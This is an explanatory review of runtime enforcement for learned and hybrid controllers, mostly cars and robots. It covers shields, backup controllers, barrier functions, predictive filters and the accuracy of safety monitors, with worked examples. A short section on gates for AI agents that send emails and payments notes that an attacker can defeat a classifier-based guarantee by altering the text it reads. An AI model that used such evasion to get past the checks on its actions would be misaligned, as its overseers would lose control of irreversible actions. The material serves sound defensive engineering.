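A car's speed and position keep changing between control cycles, so *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the property with a *hybrid automaton*, which combines discrete modes with continuous motion. Each mode has equations for how speed and distance change, and an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the car is in that mode. Each switch between modes has a *guard*, a condition that must hold when the switch happens. An extra state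 that cannot be left represents a violation.

In one example, a car with a faulty cruise controller must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 m/s, and the lead car drives at a constant 13.89 m/s. Under the automaton's rules, the car may accelerate only when the gap exceeds 100 metres, may cruise down to a gap of 70 metres, and must slow down after that. The controller issues one command per second. Each "accelerate" adds 1 m/s² to the acceleration, and "no change" continues the previous command. Without an enforcer, the gap would fall below 10 metres after about 14.5 seconds.

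| Time (s) | Controller's command | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Enforcer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | accelerate | 98.9 | 10.0 | no change |
| 1.29 | none | 100.0 | 10.0 | accelerate (delayed) |
| 2.0 | accelerate | 102.5 | 10.7 | accelerate |
| 3.0 | accelerate | 104.7 | 12.7 | accelerate |
| 5.22 | none | 100.0 | 19.4 | cruise (inserted) |
| 6.0 | cruise | 95.6 | 19.4 | cruise |
| 9.0 | accelerate | 79.2 | 19.4 | no change (suppressed) |
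| 10.67 | none | 70.0 | 19.4 | decelerate (inserted) |

The gap at 2.0 seconds follows from the equations of motion; the published table has 100.56, which is a misprint.

When a command arrives, the enforcer checks its guard. If the guard holds, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the enforcer outputs "no change" and stores the command. It then runs a reachability check, which calculates how the car will move until the next command is due and whether the current mode's invariant will fail before then. If the invariant will fail, the enforcer has to switch modes at that moment. It uses the stored command if the guard now permits it, and otherwise inserts another permitted command and discards the stored one.

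At 1.0 seconds the gap is too small for acceleration, so the enforcer stores the command. The lead car is pulling away at 3.89 m/s, and the check finds that the gap will reach 100 metres at 1.29 seconds, when the stored command becomes permissible. At 5.0 seconds the gap is 101.11 metres, and the car is approaching the lead car at 4.83 m/s while accelerating at 3 m/s². After another *s* seconds the gap will be

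101.11 − 4.83*s* − 1.5*s*²

This falls to 100 when *s* is about 0.22, so the enforcer inserts "cruise" at 5.22 seconds. An enforcer that acted only once per second would have missed this moment.

The enforcer also stores the command at 9.0 seconds, but acceleration is still forbidden when the gap reaches 70 metres at 10.67 seconds, so it discards the command and inserts "decelerate". If the car keeps slowing by 1 m/s every second, it matches the lead car's speed about 5.5 seconds later, with a gap of about 55 metres.

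That is far more than 10 metres. Under the model's assumptions, the same gentle deceleration would have been enough from a gap of 25 metres. The acceleration at 1.0 seconds was also harmless at that moment, since the car was moving more slowly than the one in front. The enforcer is transparent with respect to the automaton, which is much stricter than the 10-metre rule.

### When the guarantee holds

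Sarwar and colleagues call a property enforceable if every acceptable state of the automaton has at least one action that leads to another acceptable state, and they prove that their algorithm is sound and transparent for such properties. Read literally, this condition is too weak, because the model permits "no change" in every state, so such an action always exists. The condition also doesn't cover what happens after the switch. Suppose the gap is 10.1 metres and the car is closing at 5 m/s. Switching to full braking at 6 m/s² leads to a state that is acceptable at that instant, but the car closes another 2.1 metres before it matches the lead car's speed, so it still violates the rule.

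A sufficient condition would have to cover the time that follows. From every permitted state, some choice of commands must keep the car in permitted states indefinitely. With *v* for the car's speed and *u* for the lead car's constant speed, a car that is closing in and can brake immediately at 6 m/s² satisfies this if

gap > 10 + (*v* − *u*)² / 12

The example's thresholds of 100 and 70 metres leave ample room for this, which is why its enforcer works.

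The weakest assumption is that the lead car drives at a constant speed. Suppose the lead car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² and the follower, driving at 19.4 m/s, starts braking at the same rate one second later. The follower then needs a gap of about 45 metres to stop 10 metres short. The 70-metre threshold would be enough, but only if the enforcer detected the braking. In the formal definition, the enforcer observes the environment at every tick, but the published algorithm reads the measurements only once, at the start, and calculates all later gaps from the model. In a real car, it would have to read them again in every cycle.

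Reachability is undecidable in general, so Sarwar and his co-authors also limit their framework to classes of automata for which it is decidable, such as timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. The car's motion is more complex, because the gap changes at a rate that depends on the speed. But the enforcer starts from one known state and looks ahead at most a second, so it only has to solve a quadratic equation.

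On a laptop, the enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event. That is negligible in a one-second cycle and would be about 5% of the tenth of a second available to a driverless car. But the figure comes from a single 15-second run, and a car's designer would need to know the longest possible time rather than the average.

### Software agents that send emails and payments

AI agents that use software tools face a similar problem, because they can't take back an email or a payment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each action before the tool executes it. If the gate has reliable facts about each action, it can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it has enough memory to recognise an acceptable history. Examples are a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.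 The gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but the gate has to decide at once. It can't safely allow the payment, because the confirmation may never come, and blocking it would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have come.

Some rules, such as "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", depend on a fallible classifier. For these, Ray proves only a statistical guarantee. To keep the probability of any violation in a run of *H* actions below δ, the engineer can calibrate the classifier to miss at most a share δ/*H* of violations. For a 5% limit over ten actions, the classifier may miss at most 0.5% of violations, and calibrating it requires at least 199 recorded violations. With fewer, the target can be met only by blocking everything. The guarantee assumes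 that violations in operation resemble the recorded ones, so an attacker can invalidate it by changing the text the classifier reads.

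## How is a learned controller kept within safe actions?

An enforcer must check that a learned controller's command leaves the system a safe way to continue before passing it on. A shield looks this up in a finite model of the system. A method based on a backup controller uses a set of states from which that controller can still prevent harm. A control barrier function expresses the check as an inequality evaluated at the current moment, and a predictive filter simulates what could follow the command. All four methods depend on a model of the machine and its surroundings, and on an estimate of the current state.

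### Shields

A program computes a shield by treating the controller and its environment as opponents in a game. In each round the controller chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any outcome the model permits, including the worst. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, explain that a game is needed because an enforcer that only reads the trace may react too late.

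Consider a simplified car that moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. In each step the controller may change this speed by at most 1, the car moves, and the pedestrian may come up to 1 metre closer. The car must stay at least 1 metre away while it is moving. The program works backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the rule as losing.
2. Remove every action that could lead to a losing state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left as losing, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

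At speed 3 with a gap of 4 metres, the car can slow to 2 without a violation, leaving a gap of at least 1 metre. But from speed 2 with a gap of 1 metre, it must roll at least another metre, which makes that state losing. The program marks that state in its first round and the earlier one in its second. The states left unmarked are the winning ones.

| Speed (m per step) | Smallest winning gap |
|---|---|
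| 0 | any |
| 1 | 1 m |
| 2 | 3 m |
| 3 | 6 m |

At speed 2 with a gap of 7 metres, the car may slow down or hold its speed. Accelerating could leave it at speed 3 with a gap of 3 metres, so the shield blocks that action.

When accelerating would be unsafe, a pre-shield removes "accelerate" from the list of actions before the learned controller chooses. Engineers call this action masking. The controller still makes the decision, but it must be able to work with a restricted list. A post-shield replaces the controller's choice if it is unsafe. This works with any controller, but an engineer has to decide which replacement the shield uses.

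If the model is right, a shielded system never violates the safety property, and the shield blocks only actions after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. For a group of robots, one shield can check the joint action, or several shields can divide the checking. A correction should change the actions of as few robots as possible.

In the example, an engineer had to include speed in the state by hand. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) directly from a sequence of positions *s*. With a time step of 1, these are

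- speed: *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁
- acceleration: *s*ₜ − 2*s*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ₋₂
- jerk: *s*ₜ − 3*s*ₜ₋₁ + 3*s*ₜ₋₂ − *s*ₜ₋₃

Suppose a car's last three positions are 10, 13 and 15 metres. If the proposed next position is also 15, its speeds are 3, 2 and 0, its accelerations are −1 and −2, and its jerk is −1. Checking a jerk limit therefore takes three stored positions and the proposed next one. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, checking a limit on the *k*-th derivative can require as many as *k* stored positions.

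This memory makes the problem much larger, because 1,000 possible positions give a billion combinations of three. The researchers therefore solve the limits in order, so that the program never examines the acceleration of a car that is already going too fast. On a grid of about 540 by 120 positions with four limits, this took 24 seconds on a laptop, while solving everything at once did not finish within 60 seconds. With slightly looser limits on the same grid, both methods timed out. A car that may not brake abruptly also has to start braking earlier, and the simulated cars drove more slowly and turned more gently as the researchers added limits.

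### Shields that accept some risk

An ordinary shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely, and in traffic this might leave a car parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow a small risk instead. They model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next states with known probabilities. For each action *a*, a model checker computes *r*(*a*), the lowest probability of a violation that the controller can still achieve after taking it. The shield permits the action if

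δ · *r*(*a*) ≤ *r*\*

where *r*\* is the lowest risk of any available action and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may have up to twice the lowest risk.

| Action | Risk *r*(*a*) | δ · *r*(*a*) | Verdict (*r*\* = 0.010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.010 | 0.005 | permitted |
| Hold speed | 0.015 | 0.0075 | permitted |
| Accelerate | 0.080 | 0.040 | blocked |

This rule always permits the safest action. A fixed limit of 0.5% would block all three actions, and the shield would have to fall back on braking anyway.

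The rule does not limit the total risk over a long run. The figure of 0.015 for holding speed applies only if the controller chooses the safest action at every later step, but the controller may keep holding speed because each choice passes the test. If each choice to hold speed adds a 0.5% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 100 choices is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example in which a run ends with an unavoidable 10% risk, and before that the controller can take two optional gambles of 10% each. Either gamble alone raises the total risk to 19%, which a shield with δ = 0.5 permits. Both together raise it to 27.1%. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, the shield has to track whether the controller took the first gamble.

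For some systems, no shield, even one with memory, can both enforce a safety limit and leave every acceptable controller alone. Suppose a car enters the left or right aisle with equal probability, a reckless action in either aisle causes a certain crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A controller that is reckless in only one aisle meets the limit, while one that is reckless in both always crashes. When the car is in the left aisle, the trace doesn't show what the controller would have done in the right one, so the shield must either interfere with an acceptable controller or let the unacceptable one through. Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that such systems exist for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

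They instead start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add recorded choices one at a time. They keep an addition only if even the worst controller the shield would then permit meets the limit. The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone flown by a controller that ignores safety, with a limit of 20%.

| Shield | Risk | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
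| Ordinary | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit per step | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a per-step limit never intervened, even though the drone exceeded the overall limit. The new shields are clearly better here, and even the slowest answered about 700 queries per second. But they often needed around 40,000 construction steps to become permissive, and their guarantee depends on the engineers knowing the whole MDP.

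All of these shields are hard to compute for large systems. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on the video game Pac-Man, where a model of only the safety-relevant facts still had about 10¹² states. Computing a shield that looked ten steps ahead took about six hours for the largest maze.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that avoids most of this work by analysing only the next decision, while the machine is on its way to it. The method was tested on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake chooses a direction at each crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. The method has no guaranteed maximum time, so the machine must be able to wait for an answer, which a warehouse robot at a junction can do more easily than a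 car that may have to brake at once.

A shield can also fail to keep an agent from being trapped if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Jansen and colleagues tested a shield in Pac-Man that looked ten steps ahead. With one ghost in the maze, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded.

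### Backup controllers

In the Simplex design, a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified backup controller when the learned one is about to put the system in an unrecoverable state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling up. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from there indefinitely. The design guarantees that the system never leaves the recoverable states if it starts in one and switches in time.

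For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup controller can simply brake. At 10 m/s, with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping-distance formula from the car-park example gives 10 · 0.3 + 10² / (2 · 5) = 13 metres. If the decision module checks continuously, it can wait until the obstacle is 13 metres away before switching. If it checks every tenth of a second, and the learned controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², the car could travel another metre and reach 10.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 13.5 metres to stop, so the module must switch at about 14.5 metres. A common general rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the system's fastest rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for road vehicles, uses similar distance formulas.

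Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, uses the same relationship to calculate how often a system needs to check or communicate. In one example, a car follows another with the help of radio messages. The gap must not fall below 3 metres and can close at up to 8.5 m/s. If the follower checks every 0.3 seconds, the gap at each check must be at least 3 + 8.5 · 0.3 = 5.55 metres. A gap of 20 metres takes at least 2 seconds to shrink to 3 metres. A message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, so the follower must request the next one within 1.9 seconds. The same calculation applies to a shield, except that the system must stay within the shield's winning states instead of keeping a 3-metre gap.

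Malik assumes that each update immediately restores a safe state. This is too optimistic for a car, because receiving a message does not widen the gap. If the follower can reduce the difference in speed by 5 m/s every second, it needs another 7.2 metres to stop the gap from closing. The calculation should then start from about 10.2 metres instead of 3, which reduces the longest allowed wait to just over 1 second.

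The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup controller traditionally keeps control permanently. Their version returns control to the neural controller and retrains it after it has proposed an unsafe action. They tried it on a rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. If the thresholds for taking over and handing back are the same, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so a sensible design requires a larger safety margin before the learned controller resumes.

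The backup controller can be hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead of proving the backup controller safe in advance. They prove that their design prevents collisions within groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even when both controllers are neural networks that sometimes issue unsafe commands.

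### Control barrier functions

A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state, positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The command must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + α · *h* ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The inequality lets *h* shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it may not shrink at all, so the system cannot cross the boundary.

For the car in the car park, a suitable *h* is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully and stopped 1 metre short of the pedestrian:

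*h* = *d* − 1 − *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *d* is the gap and *a* the strongest braking, and the pedestrian stands still. If the controller commands an acceleration *u*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ *a* (α*h*/*v* − 1)

The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one, by minimising

(*u* − *u*_requested)²

subject to this limit. With a single command, the answer is the smaller of the request and the limit. With steering as well, the task becomes a quadratic program, a standard optimisation that a computer can solve quickly. The table shows what happens when a controller wants to hold its speed of 3 m/s, for *a* = 3 m/s², α = 0.5 per second and no reaction delay.

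| Gap (m) | *h* (m) | Limit on acceleration (m/s²) | Command after filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4.5 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The filter starts to intervene at a gap of 8.5 metres and brakes harder as the gap shrinks, whereas a backup controller would brake fully at a single threshold. Doubling α delays the first intervention until the gap is 5.5 metres.

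Finding a suitable *h* is difficult. The obvious choice, *h* = *d* − 1, does not work because its rate of change depends only on the current speed, which braking cannot change instantly. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that, in general, a rule about geometry alone does not ensure that a suitable command exists. Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that affine barrier functions, in which *h* depends linearly on the state, are easy to compute but have to be overly cautious.

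### Predictive filters and reachability

A predictive filter searches for a safe continuation each time it receives a command. Kim and colleagues describe a simple version called model predictive shielding:

1. Simulate the learned controller for one control period.
2. Simulate a fixed backup manoeuvre from the resulting state.
3. Permit the command if the whole path is safe and ends somewhere the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as an empty parking bay.
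4. Otherwise, carry out the backup manoeuvre.

If the machine starts with a safe backup, every permitted step leaves it with another, so it stays safe as long as the simulation matches reality. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions a more flexible version that solves an optimisation problem for each proposed command to check whether any safe continuation exists.

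A fixed backup manoeuvre can make the filter overly cautious. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot travelling down a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly swept through it. The backup manoeuvre was to retreat into a side pocket. They compared model predictive shielding, a barrier function computed from the backup manoeuvre, and a filter called gatekeeper, which searches for the longest time the learned controller can safely continue before switching to the backup. The table gives averages over five trials.

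| Method | Time the original controller stayed in charge | Reached the goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function from backup | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |

The first two methods sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then continued, because a longer search showed that it could reach safety further along. Checking the possible switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time to 1.3 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper permits every command that model predictive shielding permits. But its check in this test could extend 22 seconds ahead (10 for the original controller and 12 for the backup), and a simulated obstacle's motion is easier to predict that far ahead than a real pedestrian's.

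Reachability analysis computes every state the system could reach under any disturbance the model allows. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a car switches to a safety controller if its reachable set overlaps an obstacle or the reachable set of another car. Computing the reachable set a short time ahead from one known state is often feasible. Finding every state from which the system can stay safe is much harder, because the usual methods place a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, a robot with two position and two velocity variables needs 10⁸ grid points. Kim and colleagues' highway car has eight variables and would need 10¹⁶.

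### Cost, caution and scale

| Mechanism | Work in advance | Work per decision | Makes it overcautious | Limits its scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | solve the game or MDP | look up permitted actions | coarse model | number of states |
| Backup controller | find recoverable states | compare the state with a threshold | weak backup controller | complexity of the motion |
| Barrier function | find *h* | solve a small optimisation | poor choice of *h* or α | complexity of the motion |
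| Predictive filter | design a backup manoeuvre | simulate one or more futures | fixed manoeuvre, short search | computing time, length of forecast |
| Reachability | little, or a full grid | compute a set of futures | generous error bounds | number of variables |

A shield is the least restrictive mechanism for its finite model when the property must never fail. But a real car moves continuously, and the least restrictive enforcer for a continuous system is not computable in general. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) recommends the Simplex design for small onboard computers, partly because safety filters can make commands flicker and reachability analysis takes too long. It also warns that checks that look only one control period ahead take little computation but become overcautious if the underlying safe set is too small.

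These trade-offs suggest using different mechanisms at different levels of control. A shield suits decisions with few options and enough time for computation, such as which aisle to enter. Braking and steering need a backup controller, a barrier function or a predictive filter.

### When the model or the state estimate is wrong

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they apply to a model, which may not match the real car. Suppose the car switches to its backup controller at 13 metres, but the floor is wet and the brakes provide only 4 m/s² instead of 5. After the reaction delay, 10 metres remain, and the car reaches the obstacle at √(100 − 2 · 4 · 10) = 4.5 m/s, or about 16 km/h. All these mechanisms also fail if the car doesn't detect a pedestrian, as happened with the enforcer in the car park.

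Zhong and colleagues state that their shield is valid only if its model is more cautious than the real robot and the space that the sensors report as free really is free. They exclude unmodelled loads, sensor blind spots and flexible obstacles from the shield's guarantee.

Designers can add margins for error. If the designer assumes braking at 4 m/s² and a distance error of up to half a metre, the switching point moves from 13 to 16 metres. These margins handle errors of known size but not missed objects, and they make interventions more frequent.

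A shield can also account for uncertainty about the current state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. On the TaxiNet aircraft task, tracking one set of probabilities for the possible states took 9.4 microseconds per decision. A more cautious method based on sampling took 21 milliseconds, and computing bounds on the probabilities took 83 milliseconds. On a larger task, the sampling method took 384 milliseconds and the bounds were infeasible to compute.

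Another approach is to learn the model from data and bound its error, as Skurka and colleagues do with probability intervals. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent paper on shields with learned models. Heck and colleagues say that their shields could use a learned model and still be provably safe only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Conditions missing from the data, such as a wet floor, remain a problem, as they do for calibrated monitors.

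Engineers can also let the system adapt when the environment differs from what they expected. Könighofer and colleagues' survey describes a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor checks whether the environment behaves as assumed in the safety proof. If it does not, the learned controller may try actions that the proof would have ruled out, and training steers it back towards states that the proof's model covers. This seems sensible when the proof no longer applies, but it only reduces the risk and doesn't guarantee safety. A car would also have to brake on the wet floor at least once before its monitor could detect that the brakes were weaker than expected.

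For cases where no proposed action passes the check, Zhong and colleagues specify a fixed order of responses: the robot stops, reverses to the last state that had a permitted action, searches for more options, and finally calls a human operator, who might be a clinician in the case of a medical device. They argue that developers should report how often a robot uses these responses as well as how often it collides, because a robot that keeps stopping is of little use.

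### Learning with a shield

Shields can also protect a controller while it learns. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, so without protection it has to cause accidents before it can learn to avoid them. Jansen and colleagues trained a simulated forklift in a warehouse where other vehicles crowded around the exit. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs during training from 16% to 71%.

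However, a controller trained with a shield may never learn to avoid dangers that the shield always blocks. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in Snake experiments. One agent earned rewards for cutting off its opponent, which encouraged risky play. They trained it without a shield, with a shield, and with "informed" shields that also penalised it for each blocked action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each version won after training.

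| Training | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 741 | 925 |

Agents trained with a shield did much worse when it was removed, and the penalties only partly offset this. With the shield on, the training method hardly mattered. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a controller trained with a shield should also operate with one. The shield then becomes a permanent part of the control system, and its failure is more dangerous than it would be for a controller that had learned to avoid hazards by itself.

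## How accurate must monitors be, and how are several combined?

The accuracy a monitor needs depends on how often it checks, how rare real faults are and what the car does after an alarm. Combining monitors can catch more faults or reduce false alarms, but it helps much less if a single cause can make them all fail at once.

### False alarms per hour

If a monitor checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

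A common remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms in different images were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. That would leave 0.036 false alarms an hour, about one every 28 hours.

But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next. Missed objects also persist, according to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), because the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Suppose 1% of images still cause a false alarm, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next image. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 72 runs averaging five images, and 64% of these runs last at least three images. Requiring three alarms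 in a row leaves about 46 false alarms an hour, over a thousand times as many as if errors in different images were independent.

Waiting for the third alarm also takes at least 0.2 seconds from the first, during which a car on a motorway at 30 m/s travels 6 metres. If the monitor detects a real fault in only 70% of images, it needs 6.4 images on average to raise three alarms in a row, even if its misses are independent.

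Some delay is acceptable because a brief error often does no harm. In the case study by Salvi and colleagues, the car's tracker remembers a stopped car ahead until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash follows after five more misses. Their safety argument nevertheless assumes that every miss leads to a crash. This gives a crash probability of 0.00051 per image, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten images a second, which is far too high to be a useful bound. *The missing link* (2021) instead calculates the probability of a hazardous sequence from the probabilities of single-image errors. The formula can differ between driving conditions because these can change how the errors are related.

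### Why most alarms can be false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) · P(fault) / P(alarm)

Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. In an hour, over 36,000 images, it catches about 3.2 of 3.6 errors and raises about 360 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. Catching every error would barely raise that share. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

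Demonstrating such a low rate takes a lot of testing. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes tests of FAME, a monitor that tracks objects over time. FAME caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the driving system had not detected, and it raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper calls this strong evidence of reliability, but calculates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario at 95% confidence. If one scenario in 1,000 contained a failure, a rate of 3.6% would make more than 97% of alarms false. Using the same confidence calculation, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 scenarios without a false alarm.

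It can still make sense to act on alarms that are mostly false. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, braking is worthwhile when

*p* · (cost of ignoring a real fault) > (1 − *p*) · (cost of braking needlessly)

If ignoring a fault is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds about 0.1%, as *p* does in the example. But nobody would use a car that stopped 360 times an hour. Engineers can set a different threshold for each response, since logging an alarm does almost no harm and slowing down is less disruptive than an emergency stop.

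### Judging the monitored system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring what a monitor does for the whole system. They add up a safety score *S* and a mission score *M* over everything that happens after each prediction. With *f* for the network, *m* for the monitor and *f*\* for a network that makes no errors, their measures are the averages of

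- **safety gain:** *S*(*f*, *m*) − *S*(*f*)
- **residual hazard:** *S*(*f*\*) − *S*(*f*, *m*)
- **availability cost:** *M*(*f*) − *M*(*f*, *m*)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. The earlier figures for the runway detector come from a simplified version of these measures that scores each image separately. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the full version, which needs a simulator so that testers can replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

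Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. An emergency brake stopped the car when the detector detected a person in a danger zone, or when the monitor raised an alarm because of low image contrast or inconsistent detections. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and scored the monitor in two ways.

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
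|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three-quarters of the detector's errors with little downside by the first score, but by the second it prevents only about four of eight accidents, and the car loses 80% of its driving time. The simulated car never restarted after an alarm, so it lost the rest of the run after a single false alarm. A car that could drive on would lose less time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the monitor might prevent fewer accidents in a real car.

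A false alarm can be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone and would parachute down wherever it was if the monitor rejected every candidate. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate zone separately, but only about a third when they scored the zone the drone chose. Rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with a worse one.

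### Combining verdicts

The simplest rules for combining two monitors are to raise an alarm if either does, or only if both do. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. The "either" rule catches 96% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 9.75%, while the "both" rule catches 64% with a rate of 0.25%.

*ReAP* (2026) compares the two rules for a pair of monitors that watch robots run by learned controllers. The table shows the results of 150 runs with each of two controllers, OpenVLA and π0.

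| Controller | Alarm if | Failed runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | both | 41 | 6 |
| OpenVLA | either | 62 | 21 |
| π0 | both | 38 | 1 |
| π0 | either | 51 | 3 |

The "either" rule is clearly better for π0, where it catches 13 more failures and raises two more false alarms. For OpenVLA, the choice depends on how disruptive a needless stop is. The "both" rule also warns later, because it requires an alarm from the slower monitor.

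Dario and colleagues used the "either" rule for their three runway monitors, which together caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% that independent monitors would have caught. But the trade-off worsened with each added monitor. The box monitor alone rejected 1.7 good images for every bad one. Adding the training-data monitor to the domain and box monitors meant rejecting nearly five more good images for each additional bad one.

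A fixed rule ignores whether an error matters to the car. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), which presents the FOCETA project's approach, recommends monitoring both the components and the whole system, and combining the results to choose a response. In the car park, this could work as follows:

- **Ignore the fault.** The detector mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, but the car brakes for either.
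- **Intervene.** A pedestrian disappears from the object list in mid-lane, so the car switches to its backup controller.
- **Record the case for redesign.** The lighting is unfamiliar but the detections are consistent, so the car drives on and saves the images for training.

A system can respond to the same event in more than one of these ways. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to combine the signals. It encodes the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's plan and the car's commands separately, then merges the encodings and tracks them over time to predict safety failures. Such a monitor can account for how an error affects the car's plan, but it is another learned component that engineers have to check.

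### Confidence in a proof's assumptions

Some monitors check whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such monitors in three steps:

1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, for example that it started in a state the proof covers and moves as the model predicts.
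2. Build a monitor that estimates the probability of each assumption, and calibrate it on recorded runs. When a well-calibrated monitor reports 0.9, the assumption holds about 90% of the time.
3. Combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof.

If the proof needs both assumptions and they are independent, the combined confidence is the product

*M* = *M*₁ · *M*₂

so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. If either assumption is enough, as with two redundant sensors, the formula is *M*₁ + *M*₂ − *M*₁ · *M*₂, which gives 0.98.

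The researchers also bound the product's average calibration error. If the two monitors' calibration errors are at most *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their outputs have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the average error is at most the larger of 4*e*₁*e*₂ and

*s*₁*s*₂ + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the bound is 0.14. It applies to only two assumptions, which must be independent given the combined confidence.

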